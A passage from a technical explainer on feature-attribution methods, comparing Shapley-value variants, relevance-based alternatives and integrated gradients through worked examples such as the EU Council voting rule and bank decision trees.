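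This baseline can't explain a rejection. When only Germany, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg vote yes, the total is 11 and the motion fails. It also fails at the baseline and at every step in between, so all six scores are zero, even though a yes vote from either Italy or Belgium would have passed it. With an all-yes baseline, Italy and Belgium each score −1/2. Similarly, an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan needs a baseline that the bank would approve. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest also matching the baseline to the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then score zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on.

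*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) avoids choosing a baseline by setting $v(S)$ to 1 if changing only the features in $S$ could alter the label. For an increasing rule, this gives the same scores as an all-zeros baseline when the label is 1. When the label is 0, it gives the scores from an all-ones baseline with the sign reversed. One can also set $v(S)$ to 1 only if the features in $S$ guarantee the label, as in the winning coalitions of Létoffé and colleagues.

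For a linear score, none of the averaging matters. If $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, adding feature $i$ changes the value by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, whichever features are already there, so

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i).$$

For the vote total at the all-yes input, with the all-no input as the baseline, the Shapley scores are 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 17, turns scores of 4, 2 and 1 into shares of 0.235, 0.118 and 0.059. The corresponding shares for the label are 0.233, 0.150 and 0.

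### Averaging over the data

When no single baseline stands out, an analyst can average over many. The marginal value function keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and draws the others from the data, ignoring the values in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbf{E}\left[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\right].$$

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proves that the resulting scores equal the average of the fixed-baseline scores over every case in the dataset. If the six countries vote yes or no at random, the marginal scores at the all-yes input are 0.179 for Germany, 0.122 for the Netherlands and 0 for Luxembourg. The six countries' scores add up to 0.781, the difference between the label of 1 at that input and the average label of 14/64.

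Using one average case as the baseline saves time. It works for linear scores, where both methods give the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, but it can fail badly for labels. The average vote in the Council is half a yes, so the baseline total is 8.5, and a coalition passes the motion if its own weights add up to at least 7. Luxembourg is now decisive whenever one large country and one small one have already joined, so it scores 0.1, the same as the Netherlands. Its score changes even though the rule for whole votes hasn't, because the calculation uses half votes, which no government can cast.

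One can draw all the missing values from the same case, which preserves any correlation among them, or draw each value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two 0-or-1 features, which are always equal and are 1 half the time. When both are 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4 if the missing values come from the same case and 3/8 if they come from separate cases.

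Averaging can also give different scores to features that the rule treats alike. If Germany votes yes 90% of the time and Italy 50%, the marginal scores for the vote total at the all-yes input are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for Germany and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for Italy. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual. Their defence is sound when the question is why an output is unusual, but a difference between two marginal scores still doesn't show that the rule treats the two features differently.

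### A copied feature

The conditional value function also averages, but only over cases that match the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbf{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

If the features are independent, this is the same as the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues illustrate how the two otherwise differ with a model of two binary inputs that depends only on the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 1 half the time. The input to be explained is the one where both are 1.

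| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ in the third row. Setting $x_2$ to 1 does not change the model's output, so the marginal value stays at 1/2. But learning that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is also 1, which raises the expected output to 1. The marginal scores are therefore 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, while the conditional scores are 1/4 each.

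Conditional scores also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. If $x_1$ is the only feature included, it scores 1/2. If the analyst adds nine unused copies of $x_1$, each of the ten features scores 1/20, though the model is the same.

A null feature can even get the highest conditional score. Suppose five of the Council's members vote at random and Luxembourg always sides with the outcome they produce. At the all-yes input, the conditional scores are 0.353 for Luxembourg, 0.099 for each large country and 0.066 each for the Netherlands and Belgium. Luxembourg gets nearly half of the total because its vote alone reveals the result, even though its marginal score is still zero.

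### Which question each version answers

The marginal score measures how the output responds when someone sets the model's inputs. The conditional score measures how much a feature's value reveals about the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls these the interventional and observational versions, and argues that neither is right for every purpose.

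Their first example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, trained on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features by score, replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test almost guaranteed this result, because the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear. A feature's marginal score is then exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when its average replaces its value.

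In their second example, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about the world. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score. A lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest, and conditional scores give some credit to the dropped genes. This helps a biologist looking for genes to test, but it misdescribes the model. Chen and colleagues also consider the elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so the marginal scores are spread over them too.

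People disagree about whether crediting an unused feature is a fault. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a nonzero conditional score when they added it to the list of features. They see this as a way to detect a model that relies on substitutes for a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the forbidden feature itself. A conditional score can't distinguish the two cases, because it would be positive in both. A clear conditional score combined with a marginal score of zero across varied cases is much better evidence that the model relies on a substitute.

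Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data, with 442 patients, adding a little random noise makes every measurement unique. Any one measurement then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets all the credit. As a result, all ten features get equal scores, although the model uses only three. An analyst must smooth the data or assume a distribution, and the scores depend on that choice.

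The main objection to the marginal version is that it tests the model on combinations that never occur. In the Council this is an advantage, since it reveals the effect of each vote even if the three large members have always voted together. It is more of a concern for a learned model, which may behave erratically far from its training data. The marginal score accurately includes that behaviour, even if no real case would trigger it. Janzing and colleagues are still right that the marginal version should be used to explain the model itself. An analyst can set the model's inputs independently, however they are related in the world, and only the marginal version always gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores.

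### Exact computation

The Shapley formula has $2^{n-1}$ terms per feature. Nadel and Wettenstein note that the computation is #P-hard for neural networks. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), exact computation is generally feasible only for models whose structure an algorithm can exploit, such as linear models, tree ensembles and Gaussian processes. For other models, an analyst can estimate the scores by sampling random orders. With 1,000 orders, the standard error of Germany's score is about 0.013.

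For a threshold function with small whole-number weights, coalitions with the same size and total weight are interchangeable, so there is no need to list them separately. Let $c(k, t)$ be the number of coalitions with $k$ members and total weight $t$, excluding the feature being scored. Dynamic programming builds up these counts by adding one feature at a time.

1. Start with the empty coalition, so $c(0,0) = 1$ and every other count is 0.
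2. Admit a feature with weight $w_j$. Each existing coalition can stay as it is or take the new member, so add $c(k-1,\, t-w_j)$ to $c(k,t)$ for every $k$ and $t$, working from the largest $k$ down so that no coalition takes the same member twice.
3. After admitting all the other features, add up the counts for each size $k$ with totals from $\theta - w_i$ to $\theta - 1$. These are the coalitions where feature $i$ is decisive.
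4. Multiply each sum by $k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$ and add the results.

For Germany, the other weights are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the decisive totals run from 8 to 11. In the table below, "6 (×4)" means four coalitions with a total of 6.

| Size | After France and Italy | After the Netherlands and Belgium | After Luxembourg | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (×1) | 0 (×1) | 0 (×1) | 0 |
| 1 | 4 (×2) | 2 (×2), 4 (×2) | 1 (×1), 2 (×2), 4 (×2) | 0 |
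| 2 | 8 (×1) | 4 (×1), 6 (×4), 8 (×1) | 3 (×2), 4 (×1), 5 (×2), 6 (×4), 8 (×1) | 1 |
| 3 | none | 8 (×2), 10 (×2) | 5 (×1), 7 (×4), 8 (×2), 9 (×1), 10 (×2) | 5 |
| 4 | none | 12 (×1) | 9 (×2), 11 (×2), 12 (×1) | 4 |
| 5 | none | none | 13 (×1) | 0 |

The last column contains the counts 1, 5 and 4 from before, so the score is again 14/60. The same table also gives Germany's influence, which is the sum of these counts divided by 32. For other inputs and baselines, the same method works with the changes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ in place of the weights, though some of these changes may be negative.

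With 30 features and a cutoff of 1,500, each score takes about 1.3 million additions, whereas listing the coalitions would mean going through 537 million of them. The saving depends on the weights being small whole numbers. Converting a trained model's weights from nine decimal places to whole numbers makes the totals run into the billions, and the table can become larger than the list of coalitions. Rounding the weights first keeps the table manageable, but the scores then describe a slightly different rule, in which a null feature may no longer be null.

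### Decision trees

A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value only if the case passes every test on the path to it. Because Shapley scores are linear, one can score each leaf separately and add the results.

Nadel and Wettenstein illustrate this with a leaf of value 4 that requires an age under 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level under 210. The patient has age 35, sugar 60 and cholesterol 200. The baseline has age 60, sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. Only the patient passes the age test, so the calculation reaches the leaf only if age is known. Only the baseline passes the sugar test, so sugar must also be unknown. Both pass the cholesterol test, so cholesterol doesn't matter. This leaf therefore contributes 2 to the score for age and −2 to the score for sugar.

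Suppose a leaf of value $w$ needs $a$ features to be known and $b$ to be unknown. Each of the $a$ features scores $w/\left(a\binom{a+b}{a}\right)$, because $1/\left(a\binom{a+b}{a}\right)$ is the probability that, in a random ordering, it comes after the rest of the $a$ features and before all $b$ others. Each of the $b$ features scores $-w/\left(b\binom{a+b}{a}\right)$. Averaging these baseline scores over a background dataset gives marginal scores, often called Background SHAP.

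Until recently, large background datasets made computing Shapley scores slow. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, groups cases that pass and fail the same tests. On a dataset with 3 million cases to explain, 5 million background cases and 127 features, it took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

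*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that a single tree often uses few features. In one ensemble trained on 81 features with the CatBoost library, the average tree used only 7.5. Any feature a tree doesn't use scores zero for that tree, so Filom and colleagues could calculate the scores for every leaf in advance and look them up. For an ensemble of 1,000 trees, the preparation took 51 seconds, and scoring 100 cases then took less than a tenth of a second.

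All these methods sum over leaves, so for an ensemble they explain the summed score. The cutoff applies to that total, so the label is not a sum of contributions from separate trees, and exact Shapley scores for the label need a different calculation.

The older path-dependent method needs no background data. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, the method follows the branch that matches the feature's value when the tree tests a known feature. When the feature is unknown, the method follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The result can depend on how the tree arranges its tests, even when the arrangement doesn't affect the tree's output.

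Suppose a bank accepts applicants only if they have both a high income and a clean payment record. Of 100 training cases, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only the high income and 10 have only the clean record. Two decision trees give every applicant the same label, but one tests income first and the other tests the record first. For an accepted applicant, the value in the income-first tree is 0.8 when only income is known, because 40 of the 50 high-income cases have a clean record. When only the record is known, the value is 0.5, because income is averaged over at the root, where 50 of the 100 cases have a high income.

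| Method | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income tested first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, record tested first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The path-dependent method mixes the other two. A known feature near the root changes the averages further down, as in the conditional version, but a known feature further down can't change an average at the root. Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce. The top-ranked feature differed between them for at least 27% of cases.

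According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is so quick to compute. The original algorithm takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes versions that need only the number of leaves times the depth, though it warns that one of them is prone to rounding errors. *QuadraSHAP* writes the score as an average over $p$, like the average of Germany's influence at the start of this section. For each leaf, it averages a polynomial in $p$ whose degree is lower than the number of distinct features on the path. A standard rule for numerical integration then gives the exact answer from about half as many values of $p$ as there are features. Three well-chosen values would give Germany's 14/60. These algorithms speed up the calculation but don't change the value function,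 so the two bank trees would still receive different scores.

Fast tree algorithms can also help compute scores for other kinds of models. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits trees to imitate another model's value function and then computes exact scores from the trees. These scores are exact only for the trees, so they can be wrong for the original model in cases near a sharp threshold that the trees place slightly differently.

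## When a feature irrelevant to the outcome gets a high Shapley score

Suppose Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium pass a motion with exactly twelve votes, while Italy and Luxembourg vote no. Italy's vote doesn't affect the result, because the four yes votes would pass the motion either way. But if unknown votes are random, Italy's marginal Shapley score is −0.179, compared with 0.253 for Germany and 0.227 for the Netherlands. Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic regard scores like Italy's as a basic flaw in the method.

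Their argument starts from sufficient reasons, which many papers call abductive explanations. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the label whatever the other features are, and that would no longer fix it if any value were dropped. In the twelve-vote case, the only sufficient reason is the set of all four yes votes. When all six countries vote yes, there are four sufficient reasons. One consists of the yes votes of the three large countries, and each of the others combines the votes of two large countries with those of the Netherlands and Belgium.

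A feature is relevant at an input if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for that input's label. Italy is relevant when everyone votes yes and irrelevant in the twelve-vote case. Luxembourg is irrelevant at every input, which is the same as being a null feature.

We can also define relevance using contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the label if their values changed. The twelve-vote case has four, each a single yes voter. Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the features that appear in at least one sufficient reason are exactly those that appear in at least one contrastive explanation. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the label or to change it.

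### A search through every small rule

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the relevance of features with their Shapley scores, computed from expected values. The value $v(S)$ is the average label over all inputs that match the explained input on the features in $S$, with every input equally likely. This makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley scores are the same.

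Huang and Marques-Silva computed the scores exactly, because estimation errors could have been mistaken for faults in the scores themselves. On 3,200 inputs to six decision trees, the popular SHAP software's ranking of the features matched the exact ranking only 113 times. For a rule with four two-valued features, an exact calculation needs only the 16 rows of its truth table. The average output of the rows that match the input on the features in $S$ is $v(S)$, and $S$ is sufficient if those rows all have the same label. Huang and Marques-Silva did this at all 16 inputs of all 65,536 such rules and looked for four faults. They added a fifth in a follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). When comparing the sizes of scores, they used absolute values.

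| Fault | Rules with at least one such input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | no count given |

These percentages overstate how often the more serious faults occur, because each rule has 16 inputs on which it could show one. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of rule and input, or about one in ten. Every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one in just over 1,500 combinations, or about one in 700.

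Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with two-valued features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the tree, and at more than half of inputs for three of the trees. No relevant feature had a Shapley score of zero in any of the trees.

The follow-up paper proves that all five faults can occur in rules with arbitrarily many features, but it doesn't show how often they do. For nonzero scores on irrelevant features, the proof guarantees only that the number of affected rules is at least about the square root of the total. With four features that is around 250 rules, whereas the search found 65,320. As the number of features grows, the guaranteed share of rules approaches zero.

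One rule from the follow-up outputs 1 when $x_4$ is 1 and exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1. When all four features are 1, the rule outputs 0. The only sufficient reason for that output is that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all 1, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_4$ has a Shapley score of 0.17, while the other three features score −0.12 each. The rule is not a threshold function, because changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it.

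### Threshold functions are not exempt

A threshold function can show the same problem with only two features. The rule $x_1$ OR $x_2$ has weights 1 and 1 and cutoff 1. At the input (1, 0), $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the label 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average label is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1/2 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are. Revealing $x_2$ first lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, and revealing it second leaves the average at 1, so its score is the average of −1/4 and 0, which is −1/8. The score for $x_1$ is the average of 1/4 and 1/2, which is 3/8.

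With more features, the irrelevant one can have the largest score of all. Take the rule

$$3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \geq 4$$

at the input (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), where the total is exactly 4 and the label is 1. The four ones are the only sufficient reason, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. To find its score, note that when $x_1$ is 1 the rule needs at least one of the other features to be 1, and when $x_1$ is 0 it needs all four. The effect of learning that $x_1$ is 0 therefore depends only on how many of the others are already known.

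| Other features known | Average label, $x_1$ unknown | Average label, $x_1 = 0$ known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_1$ is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 features before it, so its score is the average of the last column, −0.3. The five scores must add up to the label minus the average label, which is 1/2. The other four scores therefore add up to 0.8, and by symmetry each is 0.2.

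The Council's rule has the same faults at some inputs. Italics mark the irrelevant voters in the table below. Luxembourg is always irrelevant and always scores zero.

| Voters in favour | Label | Germany | France | Italy | Netherlands | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Netherlands, Belgium | 1 | 0.253 | 0.253 | *−0.179* | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| Germany, France, Italy, Netherlands | 1 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 | *0.050* | *−0.122* |
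| Germany only | 0 | *0.054* | −0.097 | −0.097 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

When only Germany votes yes, its vote can't help guarantee the motion's defeat, so it is irrelevant to that outcome. Germany's Shapley score is still larger in magnitude than the Netherlands', even though votes against the motion by the Netherlands and France are together enough to defeat it.

However, a relevant feature of a threshold function can't score zero under these assumptions. Suppose the label is 1, and recode any feature with a negative weight so that all the weights are positive. A relevant feature must then have the value 1, since a 0 can't help the total reach the cutoff. Learning that a feature is 1 never lowers the average label, and it raises the average when the rest of the feature's sufficient reason is known, because the label then goes from uncertain to certain. Some of the feature's contributions are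 therefore positive and none are negative, so its score is positive. The same argument works for the label 0 with the signs reversed. So two of the five faults, those in which a relevant feature scores zero, are impossible for threshold functions.

### What the sign tells us

One can reply that a score of −0.3 for $x_1$ is correct. The label is 1 despite $x_1$ being 0, and no other feature value is stronger evidence against that label. When no other feature values are known, learning that $x_1$ is 0 lowers the probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 1/16. The Shapley score measures how much a feature's value shifted the expected output, and the negative sign means that it shifted the output away from the label. Relevance depends on whether the value is needed to guarantee the label, so an irrelevant feature can still have a large Shapley score.

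Janzing and colleagues defend marginal scores as explaining why an output differs from the average, which supports this reply. The axioms support it too. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero only for features that never change the value function, and Italy's no vote changes it for many sets of known votes. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a claim from an early paper on Shapley explanations that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, but the axiom doesn't guarantee that.

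Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply in their follow-up paper and reject it. They argue that someone who sees a score with the opposite sign to the label would be wrong to conclude that the feature could help to change the prediction, because an irrelevant feature is never necessary for changing a prediction. They are right about that, but the reply is only that the value counted against the label on average. NeurIPS rejected their paper in 2023, and they recommend that readers look at the public reviews.

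For threshold functions, every relevant feature scores higher than every irrelevant one if we count a score as positive when it favours the actual label. Suppose again that the label is 1 and the weights are positive. Relevant features then have positive scores, and an irrelevant feature with the value 0 can't score above zero. An irrelevant feature with the value 1 must have a smaller weight than any relevant feature, because otherwise it could replace that feature in a sufficient reason, and its smaller weight gives it a lower score. An irrelevant feature can therefore outrank a relevant one only if we ignore the signs.

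Even so, no fixed cutoff on the score separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. The Netherlands' score in favour of the label is 0.050 in the second row of the Council table, where it is irrelevant, but only 0.040 in the third row, where it is relevant.

This defence also fails for rules that aren't threshold functions, including many that a tree ensemble or a neural network could learn. Suppose a bank flags any payment that is both foreign and large, and any payment that meets all ten conditions on a separate list. A small foreign payment meets all ten. Those conditions are the only sufficient reason for the flag, so "foreign" is irrelevant. If all twelve features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, "foreign" scores 0.117, each of the ten conditions scores 0.092 and "small" scores −0.292. The signs are reasonable, but the irrelevant feature gets the highest score, because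 it would often have mattered if the size of the payment had been unknown.

These scores are useful to an analyst who wants to know which facts made the flag more likely than usual. But they would mislead a customer who wants to know why the bank flagged this payment. A customer who saw "foreign" at the top of the list could waste time proving that the payment was domestic.

### Smooth models have the same problem

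These results can occur without an abrupt jump in the label, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. They begin with a model that has two features and a numerical output. If $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1. If $x_1$ is 0, the output is $1 - 6\alpha$ when $x_2$ is 0 and $1 + 2\alpha$ when $x_2$ is 1, where $\alpha$ is any nonzero number.

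At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone determines the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. With uniform inputs, the average output is $1 - \alpha$ when nothing is known, 1 when $x_1$ is known, $1 + \alpha$ when $x_2$ is known and 1 when both are. Learning $x_1$ raises the average by $\alpha$ if it comes first and lowers it by $\alpha$ if it comes second, so $x_1$ scores 0. Learning $x_2$ raises the average by $2\alpha$ if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so $x_2$ scores $\alpha$, which is the entire difference between the output and its average.

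Létoffé and colleagues then construct a continuous model with the same four averages, and therefore the same scores. Its features range from 0 to 2, and it is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They also outline versions that are differentiable any chosen number of times. For continuous outputs, a set of features counts as sufficient if it keeps the output within a small tolerance of its actual value.

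These existence proofs use purpose-built models, so they don't show how often the faults occur in practice. The zero score for $x_1$ is less strange than it looks, because when $\alpha$ is close to 0, the continuous model is almost the same as $f(x) = x_1$. In a linear model, a feature at its mean has a marginal score of zero, and $x_1$ is at its mean of 1. Similarly, an applicant with an average income gets a score of zero for income even if the bank looks at nothing else. This score makes sense as a comparison with the average applicant, but concluding that the bank ignores income would be a serious error.

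Larger values of $\alpha$ give the irrelevant feature a larger Shapley score because the value function averages over the whole range of inputs, including regions far from the case being explained. Making the model smoother doesn't remove those regions from the average, so explaining a network's score instead of its label doesn't prevent irrelevant features from getting high Shapley scores.

### Asking whether the known features guarantee the label

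*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function. The new $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the label and 0 otherwise, which is the idea behind the winning coalitions described earlier. Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so irrelevant features always score zero.

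For $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \geq 4$ at (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), the value becomes 1 only when the last four features are all known. Each of those four scores 1/4, and $x_1$ scores 0. Italy likewise scores 0 in the twelve-vote case. The new value function also works for classes with no natural order, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse", which can't be meaningfully averaged.

The earlier value function is 1 if changing only the features in $S$ could alter the label. It gives these same scores, because reversing each feature order turns one calculation into the other. For an increasing rule, the repair is therefore equivalent to choosing the least favourable baseline for each label.

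One drawback is that the scores no longer include evidence against the label. If a bank accepts an applicant despite a missed payment, the missed payment scores zero, like a fact the bank never considers. Another is that sufficiency is all or nothing. A set of features that fixes the label for all but one of a million combinations of the other features has a value of 0, the same as knowing none of the features.

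Computing the scores can also be much slower for some models. For a threshold function, one evaluation with every unknown feature at its least favourable value tests whether a set is sufficient, and the dynamic programming table from the previous section then gives the scores. However, Huang and Marques-Silva consider a class of logical circuits for which fast algorithms compute expected-value scores, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Any method that gave zero to exactly the irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so it is unlikely to be fast for all such circuits. For decision trees, there are fast ways to decide relevance.

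Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid the heavy computation in their software, nuSHAP, by testing sufficiency on a sample of cases. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled case that shares the explained case's values for those features also shares its label. The test is quick and needs no access to the model's internals, but it can miss counterexamples outside the sample. In the noisy diabetes data from the previous section, where every measurement is unique, each feature would appear sufficient alone and all ten would score the same. Users can prevent this by treating similar values as equal, but the scores then depend on what counts as similar.

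On several tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, nuSHAP's top five features had essentially no correlation with SHAP's. The two methods measure different things, but this comparison can't show which is more useful.

### Counting reasons and counterexamples

Another approach is to list all the sufficient reasons and summarise them. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why a single reason isn't enough with a lender that accepts anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three sufficient reasons, and someone who sees only the first would not learn that the credit score was enough by itself.

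Biradar and colleagues propose three indices that score a feature using the sufficient reasons that contain it. The Holler-Packel index counts these reasons. The Deegan-Packel index also adds them up, but gives a reason with $k$ members a weight of $1/k$. The Responsibility index uses only the smallest of these reasons and gives the feature a score of $1/k$. This can differ from responsibility in the causal sense, which depends on how many other features must change before this one becomes decisive. Each index is the only one to satisfy its own set of axioms, and all three give irrelevant features zero. But finding even one sufficient reason is intractable for most common kinds of model, and a single input may have exponentially many.

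Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, address the all-or-nothing problem by counting adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as a changed input that gets a different label, where no smaller part of the change would be enough. Fixing any feature in a contrastive explanation rules out all the adversarial examples that the explanation covers, because they all require that feature to change. The value of a set of features is the number of adversarial examples it rules out when fixed, divided by the number of contrastive explanations.

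Their example has three features, two of which can take three values. Changing the label requires changing features 1 and 2 (one way works), features 1 and 3 (four ways) or features 2 and 3 (two ways). Knowing any two features is enough to determine the label, so the all-or-nothing value function gives each feature 1/3. The new Shapley scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, because features 1 and 3 together block the largest group of adversarial examples. An irrelevant feature belongs to no contrastive explanation, so it scores zero.

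Huang and colleagues prove that the new scores take polynomial time to compute for decision trees. For other models, the number of contrastive explanations may be exponential. The counts also depend on how many values each feature can take, so splitting income into 20 bands instead of five can raise its score even if the model treats income the same way.

When all six countries vote yes, every member except Luxembourg is relevant. The methods give these scores:

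| Method | Germany, France or Italy | Netherlands or Belgium | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, expected label | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0 |
| Shapley, sufficiency | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Shapley, adversarial examples | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Holler-Packel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 |

The Holler-Packel index gives the Netherlands and Germany the same score, because each belongs to three of the four sufficient reasons. The Deegan-Packel index gives Germany a slightly higher score, because one of the sufficient reasons containing Germany has only three members. Relevance determines which countries should get a nonzero score at this input, but not how large those scores should be.

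## Reading gradients and integrated gradients across a threshold

Most of the scores so far require running the rule on many combinations of features, which is slow for a network with thousands of inputs. Gradient methods are faster because one backward pass through a neural network computes the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The label has no useful slope, so these methods need a smooth output. For the Council, we can use the probability from the first section, $p = 1/(1+e^{-k(s-11.5)})$, where $s$ is the vote total and $k$ sets the steepness.

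### Saturation

The gradient of $p$ for a country with weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = k\,w_i\,p(1-p).$$

When all six countries vote yes, the total is 17, well above the cutoff, and $1-p$ is tiny.

| Steepness | Germany, France or Italy | Netherlands or Belgium | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.00013 | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |
| $k = 10$ | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | $3 \times 10^{-23}$ | $1 \times 10^{-23}$ |

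With $k = 10$, an ordinary computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1, so all six gradients come out as zero.

A feature's gradient can be zero even when the feature has raised the output, which is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a minimal example of a network with one feature, $x$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output.

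The tiny gradients in the table are correct, since no small change in any vote would noticeably affect the probability, but they are a poor guide to larger changes. With $k = 1$, switching Germany's vote to no lowers the probability by 0.18, 11 times what the gradient predicts.

The gradients are also in the ratio 4:2:1 at every input. An analyst who rescales them to sum to 1 recovers the weights but learns nothing about the cutoff.

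Explaining the log-odds, $k(s - 11.5)$, avoids this kind of saturation because their gradient is $kw_i$ everywhere. But this amounts to explaining the vote total, and it doesn't help if the network has flat regions before its final layer.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

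$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1. In general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, which is the efficiency axiom under another name.

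The integral has a simple answer for any model of the form $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features and $g$ is a smooth curve.

1. The gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i\,g'(w \cdot x)$.
2. Along the path, the weighted sum moves at a constant rate from $s' = w \cdot x'$ to $s = w \cdot x$. The average of $g'$ is therefore $\frac{g(s) - g(s')}{s - s'}$, provided $s$ and $s'$ differ.
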